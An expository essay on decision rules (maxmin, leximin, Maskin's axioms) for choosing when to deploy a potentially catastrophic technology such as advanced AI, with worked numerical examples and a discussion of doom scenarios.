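# Choosing when to make a risky technological transition if every date may end in doom: leximin and the Hurwicz alpha-maxmin rule

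## The timing problem and how to choose without probabilities

The timing problem is the question of when a society should introduce a technology that might destroy it but would, if the introduction went well, remove other ongoing dangers. It belongs to decision theory and to the study of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of an equally complete and permanent loss. Most of the recent literature concerns advanced artificial intelligence, but a geoengineering scheme that could either end climate risk or go badly wrong at the start poses the same problem.

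The timing problem involves two risks. The *background hazard*, or state risk, is the yearly chance of catastrophe before the society makes the transition, for instance from nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. The *transition risk*, or step risk, is the one-off chance that the transition itself ends in catastrophe. Waiting gives researchers time to reduce the transition risk but prolongs exposure to the background hazard. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares the situation to that of a heart patient who could postpone a risky operation in the hope of a better surgeon but may die of the disease while waiting.

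Calculus can find the best date for the transition if the risks are known. When they aren't, decision theorists often use *maxmin*, which picks the date with the best worst case. But if a scenario that nobody can rule out ends in doom at every date, all dates have the same worst case and maxmin can't choose between them. Two remedies are *leximin*, which then compares the next-worst scenarios, and the *Hurwicz* or *alpha-maxmin* rule, which takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases.

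### A minimal model of the best date

Let the transition date T be the number of years from now at which the society deploys the technology, and write λ for the background hazard. A society under a constant hazard survives to date T with probability e^(−λT), the simplest case of the survival formula that Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use for hazards that change over time. The transition risk starts at q and shrinks at rate ρ a year, so at date T it stands at q·e^(−ρT). The society succeeds if it survives the wait and then the transition. Its success chance is therefore

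W(T) = e^(−λT) · (1 − q·e^(−ρT)).

Bostrom credits this minimal trade-off to an essay that Binder published in 2021. The slope of the curve is

W′(T) = e^(−λT) · [(λ + ρ)·q·e^(−ρT) − λ].

The bracket shrinks steadily as T grows, so the success chance has a single peak, at the date when the bracket reaches zero. At that date the remaining transition risk equals λ/(λ + ρ). Call the remaining risk r. The same condition then reads ρr = λ(1 − r), and in this form it has a plain meaning. One more year of waiting removes about ρr of transition risk. It costs λ, multiplied by the chance 1 − r that a transition made today would have succeeded. Waiting pays until the two are equal. Solving for the date gives

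T* = (1/ρ) · ln(q(λ + ρ)/λ),

or zero if the expression is negative, which happens when the starting risk q is already below the threshold λ/(λ + ρ).

The starting risk affects how long the society takes to reach the threshold, but not the threshold itself. Doubling q adds (ln 2)/ρ years, about seven if ρ is 10 percent. Permanent refusal is not the best policy at any starting risk below 100 percent, because a constant hazard will eventually destroy a society that waits forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner similarly argue that long-run survival is impossible if technological stagnation leaves the hazard permanently above zero.

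Binder's example sets λ at 0.1 percent a year and ρ at 10 percent. The threshold is 0.001/0.101, so the society should deploy once the remaining transition risk has fallen to about 1 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, that takes 39 years. Waiting that long gives a 95 percent chance of success, compared with 50 percent for deploying immediately. The table keeps q at 50 percent and varies λ and ρ.

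| λ (per year) | ρ (per year) | Transition risk at the best date | Best date T* | Success chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 1.0% | 39 years | 95% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 0.1% | 62 years | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 9.1% | 17 years | 77% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.2% | 11 years | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.1% | 170 years | 77% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% | now | 50% |

A tenfold error in the background hazard moves the date by about 22 years in either direction. Errors in the rate of safety progress, ρ, matter more. As ρ falls from 50 percent to 1 percent, the best delay grows from 11 years to 170. It peaks at about 230 years when ρ is roughly a third of a percent, and is zero at 0.1 percent, because so little safety accrues each year that the wait is not worth its dangers. A planner who learned only that safety progress was slower than expected would not know whether to postpone the transition or bring it forward.

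### Bostrom's delay tables

Bostrom's 2026 paper builds a related model with a different aim. It takes a *person-affecting* standpoint, which counts the interests of people who already exist and leaves future generations for separate treatment. The aim is to maximize the expected remaining years of life of people now living, and the main drawback of waiting is that they keep dying of ordinary causes. Bostrom assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, which corresponds to a mortality of 2.5 percent a year. After a successful launch, he assumes they have about 1,400 years, based on everyone keeping the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. Under these assumptions, launching immediately gives more expected years of life than never launching, as long as the chance that the launch kills everyone is below 97 percent.

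To choose the launch date, Bostrom assumes that the risk of a fatal launch declines at a steady rate. If m₀ is mortality before the launch and m₁ is mortality after it, the best date in this report's notation is (1/ρ)·ln(q(m₀ + ρ)/(m₀ − m₁)). This is the earlier formula with ordinary mortality in place of the background hazard and a small correction for the deaths that continue after a successful launch. Bostrom states safety progress as the percentage of risk removed each year, converts it to a continuous rate, and tabulates the resulting delays for starting risks from 1 to 99 percent.

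According to the table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, at a starting risk of 80 percent it is optimal to launch immediately if safety progress is zero or 0.1 percent a year. The optimal delay is 14.3 years at 1 percent, 13.8 years at 10 percent, 4.6 years at 50 percent and 1.1 years at 99 percent. An early launch is thus favoured both when progress is very fast, because the safety work is soon done, and when it is very slow, because waiting reduces the risk too little. The formula gives the longest delay, about 20 years, at a rate of about 2.5 percent a year, which falls between the rates in the table.

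These delays are short largely because of the standpoint. With the same 80 percent starting risk and 10 percent yearly progress, but with a 0.1 percent hazard of catastrophe for civilization as the only drawback of waiting, the best delay is 42 years instead of 13.8. In Bostrom's model, a 3 percent discount rate on future years of life lengthens the delay at 1 percent progress from 14.3 to 75.8 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life before it, the delay falls to 27.1 years. Values therefore account for part of the disagreement about dates. The rest comes from λ, q and ρ, which nobody has measured well.

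### Reasons to withhold probabilities

There is good evidence on the background hazard only for natural causes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the natural extinction hazard is below one in 870,000 a year, based on the long record of natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammal species. Binder's 0.1 percent is at least 870 times as large, so practically all of it must come from human activity, for which no comparable record exists.

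There are many estimates of the transition risk, but they disagree. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compares several. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, works with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe over an 18-month sprint to AI that outperforms top experts. The Samotsvety forecasters gave a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. Surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 percent. These figures concern somewhat different events and periods, which explains some of the spread but hardly all of it. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, review the wider literature, from authors who expect extinction to economists who think both the fears and the hopes are hugely exaggerated, and conclude that the probabilities remain highly uncertain.

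The rate of safety progress is the least well known of the three. As Gan points out, nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. Gan therefore assigns no probabilities to the productivity of research and asks what a regulator can guarantee at every productivity it cannot rule out. In the paper's main scenario, the regulator wants to cap the monthly hazard and delay AI development by at most a year. No policy can guarantee both if the productivity of research might be less than 0.57 times the scenario's central value. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) take a similar approach to an irreversible technology whose dangers become known only gradually. They look for a rule that holds up however the developing firm learns, and arrive at a speed limit that adapts over time.

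A Bayesian, who represents all uncertainty by a single probability distribution, will object that we can still use one when evidence is thin, because a probability can express a judgment. People make such judgments all the time. Bostrom does so when he adds safety tests to his model and gives equal odds to seven starting risks between 1 and 99 percent. The objection is strong when the answer doesn't depend much on the judgment, but here it often does, as a small example with invented numbers shows.

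Suppose the experts cannot rule out either of two scenarios. In the *calm* scenario, the background hazard λ is low, at 0.1 percent, and the transition is dangerous, with q at 50 percent. In the *exposed* scenario, λ is ten times as high, at 1 percent, and the transition is less dangerous, with q at 20 percent. In both scenarios, ρ is 10 percent. The best date is 39 years from now in the calm scenario and about 8 years from now in the exposed one. A planner who gives the calm scenario a probability of 10 percent should deploy after about 10 years. At 50 percent, the planner should wait 20 years, and at 90 percent, 34 years. If the evidence doesn't support any particular probability within that range, the date depends mostly on a probability that the planner chose arbitrarily.

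### Sets of priors, dominance and maxmin

People seem to treat unknown odds differently from known ones. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, start from an experiment that Ellsberg proposed in 1961. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and another holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportion. A correct bet on the colour of a drawn ball pays $100. Many people do not care which colour they bet on in either urn, but prefer to bet on the first urn. No single probability fits this pattern, because indifference between the colours in the second urn implies even odds, which would make bets on the two urns equally good.

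Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation is that the person has too little information to settle on one probability distribution, or *prior*, and so considers a set of them. The person values each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set. If the share of black balls in the second urn could be anything from 40 to 60 percent, the lowest expected payoff from betting on either colour there is $40, compared with $50 for the first urn. In the version published in 1989, they prove that a person whose preferences satisfy five axioms must behave as if applying this rule with some set of priors. One of the axioms, uncertainty aversion, requires that a mixture of two equally good options be at least as good as either. They also link the rule to the statistician Abraham Wald, who wrote in 1950 that a worst-case solution is reasonable when a prior does not exist or is unknown.

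Their theorem recovers the set of priors from a person's choices, whatever led to those choices, so it doesn't establish which priors should belong in the set. The timing problem needs a set based on evidence, and the definitions for it follow.

A *scenario* is one admissible set of values for λ, q and ρ, with no probability attached. The *set of priors* contains every probability distribution over scenarios that the evidence does not exclude. The *worst-case score* m(T) of a date is its lowest success chance over all admissible scenarios, and the *best-case score* M(T) is its highest. *Maxmin* selects the date with the highest m(T). The scores in the example are as follows.

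| Date T | Calm scenario | Exposed scenario | m(T) | M(T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| now | 50.0% | 80.0% | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 years | 80.8% | 83.8% | 80.8% | 83.8% |
| 20 years | 91.4% | 79.7% | 79.7% | 91.4% |
| 30 years | 94.6% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 94.6% |
| 40 years | 95.2% | 66.8% | 66.8% | 95.2% |
| 50 years | 94.8% | 60.6% | 60.6% | 94.8% |

Some dates can be ruled out without deciding how pessimistic to be. One date *dominates* another if its success chance is at least as high in every admissible scenario and higher in at least one. Waiting 40 years dominates waiting 50, since it does better in both columns. Both success curves rise until about year 8 and fall after year 39, so every date outside that interval is dominated by one of its endpoints. Dominance needs no probabilities and hardly anyone disputes it, but it can't rank the dates between years 8 and 39, because each additional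 year there raises the chance of success in the calm scenario and lowers it in the exposed one.

Maxmin selects a transition after 11.7 years, when the two scenarios' curves cross and the worst-case score is highest. The success chance is then 83.4 percent in either scenario. Before that date, the calm scenario is the worse of the two because the transition is still so dangerous, and afterward the exposed scenario is worse because the wait has been so long. If the world is in fact calm, the planner gives up a better chance in return for this guarantee, since waiting until year 39 would have raised the success chance to 95 percent.

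So far m(T) has looked at scenarios one at a time, while Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule looks at priors. The two agree if the set of priors contains every possible mixture of the scenarios. Let a prior give scenario s the weight p_s, where the weights are non-negative and add up to one. The expected success chance of date T is then the sum of p_s·W_s(T). An average cannot lie below the smallest of the numbers that go into it, so under every prior the expected success chance is at least m(T). The prior that puts all its weight on the worst scenario reaches m(T) exactly. Hence

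lowest expected success chance of date T = lowest W_s(T) over all scenarios s = m(T).

The worst prior may differ from date to date. At year 10 it assigns probability 1 to the world being calm, and at year 20 it assigns probability 1 to the world being exposed.

Evidence that rules out extreme priors can change the recommended delay. Suppose the evidence, though weak, establishes that each scenario has a probability of at least 25 percent. The lowest expected success chance at year 10 is then three quarters of 80.8 percent plus one quarter of 83.8 percent, or 81.6 percent. At year 20 it is 82.6 percent, so year 20 now ranks above year 10, and the best date moves from 11.7 years to a little under 14. Without such evidence, each date's score depends only on its worst scenario, however many others the planner considers. If one admissible scenario has a success chance of zero at every date, then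 m(T) is zero for all of them.

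## How a doom scenario makes every date look equally bad

A larger example shows how one hopeless scenario stops maxmin from distinguishing between dates. The numbers are again invented. There are five candidate dates (now, and 10, 20, 40 and 80 years from now) and, at first, three scenarios. In *Easy*, the transition is nearly safe now and the background hazard is low. In *Slow progress*, a transition today would probably end in catastrophe, and safety research removes only about 2 percent of the remaining risk each year. In *Dangerous waiting*, the transition risk is moderate, but the background hazard is 2 percent a year, so the society has less than an even chance of surviving a 40-year wait. The table gives the chances of success in these three scenarios and, below them, in a fourth called *Doom*.

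| Scenario | λ | q | ρ | Now | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years | 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 98.0% | 98.3% | 97.8% | 96.0% | 92.3% |
| Slow progress | 0.2% | 90% | 2% | 10.0% | 25.8% | 38.1% | 55.0% | 69.7% |
| Dangerous waiting | 2% | 30% | 5% | 70.0% | 67.0% | 59.6% | 43.1% | 20.1% |
| *Worst case without Doom* | | | | 10.0% | 25.8% | 38.1% | 43.1% | 20.1% |
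| Doom | any | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| *Worst case with Doom* | | | | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without Doom, none of the five dates dominates another, and the best date depends on the scenario: 1 year from now in Dangerous waiting, 7 years in Easy and 115 years in Slow progress. Maxmin picks year 40, which guarantees a 43.1 percent chance of success. That guarantee is 33 points higher than for an immediate transition, but the chance of success is 2 points lower in Easy and 27 points lower in Dangerous waiting. If the planner could choose any date, maxmin would pick year 32, where the curves for Slow progress and Dangerous waiting cross at 49 percent.

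Now suppose that the experts cannot rule out Doom, a scenario in which the transition fails however much research precedes it. All five worst-case scores drop to zero. Year 40 no longer ranks above year 80 or an immediate transition, although the other three rows have not changed.

### When the worst cases tie exactly

A tie at zero arises exactly when

for every date T, some admissible scenario s has W_s(T) = 0.

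In the model's formula, the chance of surviving the wait, e^(−λT), is always above zero. The chance of success at a later date is therefore zero only if the remaining transition risk, q·e^(−ρT), is still 100 percent, which requires q = 1 and ρ = 0. Excluding this case doesn't help a planner who still admits every q below 1 and every ρ above zero, because the chance of success can then be arbitrarily close to zero at every date.

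A single hopeless scenario is enough to make every date tie, but dates can also tie without one. Suppose that in one scenario a catastrophe will certainly strike in year 15 unless the technology is already in place, and that in another any transition before year 20 will certainly fail. Every date is then fatal in at least one scenario, so every date has a worst-case score of zero, even though each scenario alone has good dates.

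The dates can also tie at a score above zero. If λ and ρ are both zero, the success chance is 1 − q at every date. If such a scenario, with q at 95 percent, is added to Easy, Slow progress and Dangerous waiting, all five dates have a worst-case score of 5 percent. Maxmin cannot rank the dates when the worst scenario gives them all the same chance of success. Doom is the extreme case, because no other scenario can score below it. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds a similar cancellation in a race between developers, where a catastrophe that causes every player the same loss drops out of each player's comparison between deploying and waiting.

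### Catastrophes that no date escapes

Doom can also come from outside the transition. The model assumes that a successful transition ends the background hazard, but some catastrophes might still happen afterward. To allow for them, one can multiply W(T) by the chance that the society survives them. If that chance is zero for every transition date, the product is zero for every date too.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) argues against maximin (another name for maxmin) using a catastrophe of this kind, a vacuum phase transition. This is a change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. One may have started in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and could reach us at any moment. Since we cannot eliminate such risks, the worst outcome of every action includes extinction. Maximin would then favour the action with the greatest benefit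 on the assumption that extinction is imminent, so we should all start "partying as if there were no tomorrow". Bostrom finds this implausible and instead proposes *maxipok*, the rule of thumb of maximizing the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. The success chance W(T) is that probability within a single scenario, but to apply maxipok we need one probability for each action, so we need a way to weigh the scenarios against each other.

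Bostrom's argument concerns outcomes, whereas the table compares scenarios. Extinction is a possible outcome at every date even in Easy, since no success chance there reaches 100 percent. A planner who applied maxmin to outcomes would therefore face a tie even without considering Doom. Maxmin is less fragile when applied to scenarios. A remote possibility of a vacuum phase transition lowers each success chance slightly and does not change the ranking of dates. The rule fails only if the planner includes a scenario in which the catastrophe is certain or nearly certain.

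The argument also depends on extinction being the worst possible outcome. Someone who thinks lasting misery would be worse could reply that maximin requires us to work to prevent that misery rather than spend our time partying.

### Counting the years before the catastrophe

So far the score has counted only whether the society comes through. Bostrom's party depends on a richer score, in which the time before the catastrophe also has value. Such a score can break the tie between dates, and Bostrom's 2026 model of launch dates supplies one. With m₀ and m₁ again standing for mortality before and after the launch, the expected remaining years of life are

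E(T) = (1 − e^(−m₀T))/m₀ + e^(−m₀T) · (1 − q·e^(−ρT))/m₁.

The first term is the number of years people live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see a successful launch, multiplied by the 1,400 years Bostrom assumes would follow.

In Doom the second term is zero. At a mortality of 2.5 percent a year, people can expect no further years if the launch happens now, 8.8 if it happens in year 10, 15.7 in year 20, 25.3 in year 40 and 34.6 in year 80. If it never happens, they can expect 40. The dates no longer tie, and each postponement improves the result. If all scenarios share the same mortality, Doom is still the worst at every date, because the others add a positive second term to the same first term. Maxmin therefore recommends never launching.

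The same recommendation appears in Bostrom's model without any worst-case reasoning. If there is no safety progress, the formula reduces to

E(T) = 1/m₀ + e^(−m₀T) · [(1 − q)/m₁ − 1/m₀],

and the bracket compares the years gained by an immediate launch with the 40 years that people have anyway. If it is positive, the best date is now, and if it is negative, the best date is never. No intermediate date can be best. At a 99 percent risk, for example, an immediate launch offers 14 expected years, so Bostrom lists very high risk with negligible progress as a corner case in which the model advises against launching at all.

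This advice is sound for someone who knows that the risk is that high, but maxmin also gives it to someone who merely cannot rule the possibility out. In Easy, an immediate launch would yield about 1,370 expected years, and the planner gives up all but 40 of them to protect at most 40 in Doom. The recommendation also depends on details of the other scenarios. If the extra hazard in Dangerous waiting shortens lives too, people there can expect only 22 years without a launch. That is less than the 34.6 years they can expect in Doom with a launch in year 80, so maxmin would choose year 80 over never, assuming Doom itself has no background hazard.

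If the doom has an external cause, maxmin can recommend making the transition immediately. Suppose a catastrophe will strike in 30 years whatever anyone does, and the technology would make life twice as good until then. An immediate transition is then worth 60 years at the present quality of life, compared with 50 if the society waits 10 years and 40 if it waits 20. Whether maxmin recommends "never" or "now" therefore depends on which kind of doom the planner considers, and on benefits that are small compared with what is at stake in the scenarios where the society can survive.

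### Near-ties

An exact tie is unlikely in practice, because few people who expect doom would insist that the chance of success is exactly zero at every date. If that chance varies even slightly between dates, maxmin selects the date where it is highest. Consider two variants of Doom. In *Doom, slightly better late*, λ is 0.2 percent, the transition risk starts at 100 percent, and research reduces it by 0.05 percent a year. In *Doom, slightly better early*, λ is 5 percent, and the transition risk is 99 percent and never falls. When either variant is added to the three original scenarios, it is the worst case at all five dates.

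| Added to the three original scenarios | Now | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years | 80 years | Maxmin picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doom, slightly better late | 0% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 3.3% | year 80 |
| Doom, slightly better early | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.02% | now |
| Both (lower score of the two) | 0% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.02% | year 10 |

The late variant moves maxmin's choice from year 40 to year 80, which gains 1.5 points if the variant is true and loses 23 if Dangerous waiting is true. The early variant moves the choice from year 40 to now, which gains less than one point if that variant is true and loses 45 if Slow progress is true. Outcomes also improve in some other scenarios, as when year 80 replaces year 40 in Slow progress, but maxmin would make the same choices without those gains.

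Making the differences smaller doesn't help. When q is 100 percent, the success chance peaks at

T* = (1/ρ) · ln(1 + ρ/λ),

which approaches 1/λ as ρ shrinks. In the late variant, the peak is at 446 years, and with still slower progress it would move toward 500. If research were a thousand times less productive, all the scores in that row would be about a thousand times smaller, but year 80 would still have the highest. Only when ρ is exactly zero does the preference for year 80 disappear. The recommendation therefore jumps at a point where the scenario itself hardly changes.

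The result is worse when the date can be chosen freely. With the late variant in the set, maxmin recommends waiting 147 years. The success chance in Dangerous waiting has by then fallen to 5.3 percent, and this is the first date at which it is as low as the chance in the doom variant. Until then, maxmin favors waiting even though each delay lowers the chance of success in Dangerous waiting.

Even 1.5 points may be a large difference when the survival of humanity is at stake. Bostrom estimates that cutting existential risk by even a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. But the same reasoning applies to the 23 points lost in Dangerous waiting. If these two scenarios were all that mattered, year 80 would be the better choice only if the late variant were more than 15 times as probable as Dangerous waiting. A planner can doubt that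 without having precise probabilities. The choice also depends on whether the rate of safety progress is 0.05 percent a year or zero, a difference far too small for anyone to measure.

### When eliminating the worst case is reasonable

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2024) asks when regulators should use maximin if they can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. He starts from the philosopher John Rawls's defence of the rule for cases where the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures, and would find the worst outcomes of the alternatives unacceptable. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives an example in which one option leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without probabilities, it seems sensible to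 choose the second option and give up the chance of an extra $50.

Sunstein objects that the choice is close to trivial when people can remove an unknown danger of catastrophe by giving up almost nothing, because they clearly should do so. Real precautions usually require giving up much more. Eliminating the worst cases from artificial intelligence, for example, would also eliminate large gains in health, safety and income. A society that spent whatever it took on catastrophic hazards of unknown probability might have nothing left for hazards that are 90 percent likely and very bad, though not catastrophic. Sunstein rejects economists' standard complaint that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion, because it presupposes probabilities that the chooser lacks. He advises choosers to ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding it.

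The answers to these questions differ between the original example and the versions with doom. Among Easy, Slow progress and Dangerous waiting, the choice of date changes the worst-case score by as much as 33 points and the best-case score by only 6. By Sunstein's standard, that is a fairly good case for maxmin, though the 27 points lost in Dangerous waiting count against it. Once Doom is in the set, the defence of maxmin no longer applies. Rawls's chooser gives up possible gains in return for an assured minimum, but here the chosen date may end in catastrophe just as the rejected ones may.

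Sunstein gives an example of a near-tie with the same structure, in which one option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, and another has a best of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin selects the first. Whether that is wise depends on what the numbers represent. If the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, the choice is attractive, but if the difference hardly matters, the chance of 15 should count for more. This comparison requires no probabilities, but it does require a scale on which the sizes of differences are meaningful. Success chances provide such a scale, and on it the move from year 40 to year 80 looks like a bad trade-off.

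Sunstein suggests that *maximax*, which picks the option with the highest best-case outcome, may be the right rule when the downsides are roughly equal and one option has a much better upside. In the table with Doom, maximax would choose year 10, because Easy reaches 98.3 percent there. But that is not much better than the best case at other dates, and the success chance in Slow progress would be only 25.8 percent, compared with 55 percent at year 40. Maximax misses this difference because it uses only each date's best scenario, so it ignores as much of the table as a rule that uses only the worst.

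### Whether doom belongs in the set

The simplest solution would be to exclude the doom scenario from the set. Gardiner applies maximin only to credible threats, and by that test a planner could probably exclude the vacuum phase transition. Doom from advanced AI is harder to exclude, because people who have worked on the subject for decades argue for a view close to this.

The best-known statement of a doom scenario comes from Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. They call the default outcome lethal but the situation not hopeless, since people can still prevent the technology from being built.

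Their institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), attaches similar conditions in its position statement *The Problem*. Its research leadership puts the chance of extinction at upward of 90 percent if governments don't respond aggressively in the near term. The main reason is that developers train today's systems by trial and error without understanding their inner workings, and they might get no second chance after a mistake with a superintelligence. MIRI therefore considers the odds of success extraordinarily low if someone builds a superintelligence within the next decade. It thinks a survivable path probably requires a long delay, perhaps spanning several generations of researchers.

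None of this means that every date ends in doom. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to the book, that it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds, and they reject "now or never" as a false dichotomy. Another supplement, *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, describes a ban on frontier AI development as a way to give biotechnology time to raise human intelligence, until researchers are capable enough to get the transition right on the first attempt.

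In the model, this is a transition risk that stays near 100 percent for decades and then falls. Suppose, for illustration, that every transition fails for the first 30 years, that the risk then declines at 3 percent a year, and that the background hazard is 0.2 percent. The chance of success is zero now and in years 10 and 20, 24 percent in year 40, and 66 percent in year 80. When this scenario is added to Easy, Slow progress and Dangerous waiting, maxmin still picks year 40. A planner who models the book's title as Doom, with q at 100 percent and ρ at zero forever, assumes more than the book argues for.

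But they are also pessimistic about bans. The supplement on monitoring warns that researchers would probably find much more efficient ways to build AI eventually, or that a rogue actor might get around the ban. On their assumptions, an unauthorized launch during the wait would be fatal, so in the model it is part of the background hazard. If that raises λ to 5 percent a year in the illustration, the chance of success does not exceed 4 percent at any date. This is a doom scenario after all, with chances of success so low that the dates nearly tie. MIRI itself thinks the world is extremely unlikely to have as much time as the problem may require.

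The surveys cited earlier suggest that many experts consider such a scenario improbable. Maxmin over scenarios can't take this into account, because any scenario in the set can determine the choice, however improbable it is, unless it is removed altogether. Sunstein notices the same puzzle in Gardiner's credibility test, since dismissing an outcome as unrealistic already requires a judgment about its probability. A planner willing to make that judgment could also keep the scenario and cap its weight, which would let the other scenarios influence the choice again. Without that judgment, the planner has no principled way to remove the scenario and needs a rule that can compare the dates while it remains in the set.

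## Leximin: comparing dates by the next-worst scenario

Leximin ranks dates by their worst cases, as maxmin does, and then breaks any ties by comparing the next-worst cases. For each date, the planner lists the chances of success in each scenario from lowest to highest, then keeps only the dates with the highest first entry. If several dates remain, the planner compares their second entries, then their third, until one date remains or there are no more entries to compare. Two dates tie only if their sorted lists are identical.

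With exact Doom in the set, the sorted lists look like this.

| Date | Lowest | Second-lowest | Third-lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| now | 0% (Doom) | 10.0% (Slow progress) | 70.0% (Dangerous waiting) | 98.0% (Easy) |
| 10 years | 0% (Doom) | 25.8% (Slow progress) | 67.0% (Dangerous waiting) | 98.3% (Easy) |
| 20 years | 0% (Doom) | 38.1% (Slow progress) | 59.6% (Dangerous waiting) | 97.8% (Easy) |
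| 40 years | 0% (Doom) | 43.1% (Dangerous waiting) | 55.0% (Slow progress) | 96.0% (Easy) |
| 80 years | 0% (Doom) | 20.1% (Dangerous waiting) | 69.7% (Slow progress) | 92.3% (Easy) |

The lowest entry is zero at every date, so leximin compares the second-lowest entries. It ranks year 40 first, followed by years 20, 10 and 80, with an immediate transition last. The second-lowest entry comes from Slow progress at the three early dates and from Dangerous waiting at the two late ones, but this doesn't affect the ranking because leximin sorts the entries without regard to scenario. If the planner can choose any date, leximin picks year 32. In both cases, maxmin picked the same date before Doom was added to the set.

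### Scenarios in which every option is equivalent

A scenario that gives every date the same success chance never affects leximin's ranking. A date's count at level x is the number of scenarios in which its success chance is x or less. Of two dates, leximin prefers the one with the smaller count at the lowest level where their counts differ. A scenario that gives both dates the same chance c adds one to both counts at every level from c upward, so it doesn't change the difference between them. This holds for any c, including zero, as in Doom.

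Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, made this property a condition on rational choice and called it independence of non-discriminating states. It requires that adding states (scenarios, in the timing problem) in which all the available options are equivalent not change the choice. Maskin likens it to a separability axiom that the economist Gérard Debreu used in utility theory. In social choice theory, which studies how to rank policies based on the welfare of many people, the counterpart is that adding people who are indifferent between all the policies should not affect the ranking.

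Maxmin violates the condition even without a hopeless scenario. Adding the earlier scenario with a 5 percent chance of success at every date made all five dates tie under maxmin. Leximin then compares the second-lowest entries, which are the same as when Doom is added, so it still selects year 40.

### The conditions that single out leximin

Independence of non-discriminating states is not enough for leximin, so Maskin combines it with the other conditions in this table, stated here for dates.

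| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Ordering | The rule ranks all the dates, with ties allowed, and the ranking of two dates does not depend on which other dates are available. |
| Admissibility | The rule never picks a date that another available date dominates. |
| Symmetry | The labels of scenarios and dates make no difference. |
| Independence of non-discriminating states | A scenario in which all the dates are equivalent makes no difference. |
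| Ordinality | Only the order of the outcomes matters, so the size of the gaps between them makes no difference. |
| Weak pessimism | In at least one decision problem, the rule rejects an option whose best outcome is better than that of the option it picks. |

The first five conditions leave two rules, leximin and *leximax*. Leximax compares the best scenarios first, then the second-best, and so on. It would choose year 10 in the example, because of the 98.3 percent in Easy. Weak pessimism rules out leximax, leaving only leximin.

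Maskin proves the result by treating each scenario as a person and each option as a social policy, then applying a theorem by the economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers about ranking policies when we can tell who is better off than whom but not by how much. He assumes that the chooser either distinguishes infinitely many levels of outcome or is indifferent between all outcomes. Chances of success meet this assumption because they can take any value between zero and one. The result fails if there are only three levels (low, middle and high), because a rule that follows leximin except that it prefers one low and two high outcomes to three middle ones also satisfies all the conditions in the table.

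Under ordinality, only the order of the success chances counts, so one instance of pessimism is enough to produce a rule that always looks at the worst case first. Suppose one date has success chances of 10 and 90 percent in two scenarios, and another has 40 and 50 percent. All that matters is that the second pair lies between the numbers of the first, so the verdict must be the same as for 10 and 99 percent against 11 and 12 percent. The two dates cannot tie, because the first would then also tie with a third date that offers 41 and 51 percent, which is better than the second in both scenarios. The rule must therefore prefer the narrower pair in every such case or the wider pair in every such case.

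Ordinality is also the hardest condition to accept for the timing problem. Maskin argues that it is odd to require preferences to obey axioms about probabilities in a theory designed to do without them. But success chances already provide a scale for comparing the sizes of gains and losses, which leximin does not use.

Another of Maskin's theorems keeps a numerical scale for outcomes and replaces ordinality with continuity, the condition that tiny changes in the outcomes cannot make the choice jump. Together with ordering, admissibility, symmetry and independence of non-discriminating states, this leads to the *principle of insufficient reason*, which gives every scenario the same probability. This rule narrowly favours year 20. With Doom in the set, the average success chances are 44.5 percent now, 47.8 in year 10, 48.9 in year 20, 48.5 in year 40 and 45.5 in year 80. Without Doom, each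 average is a third higher and the ranking is the same. Doom therefore doesn't affect the ranking under either rule, and a planner who accepts Maskin's independence condition still has to choose between year 20 and year 40, which leximin favours because of ordinality and pessimism.

### Dominated dates

When maxmin ties two dates, it allows the planner to choose either, even if one is plainly better. Suppose the planner can rule out Dangerous waiting and must choose between an immediate transition and one in year 10.

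| Scenario | Now | 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| Slow progress | 10.0% | 25.8% |
| Doom | 0% | 0% |

Year 10 dominates an immediate transition, since it is better in two scenarios and equal in the third. Maxmin gives both dates a score of zero and permits either. Leximin then compares their next-worst scores, 25.8 percent for year 10 and 10.0 percent for an immediate transition, and picks year 10. Leximin never picks a dominated date from a finite table, because raising some numbers in a list without lowering any raises at least one entry of the sorted list and lowers none.

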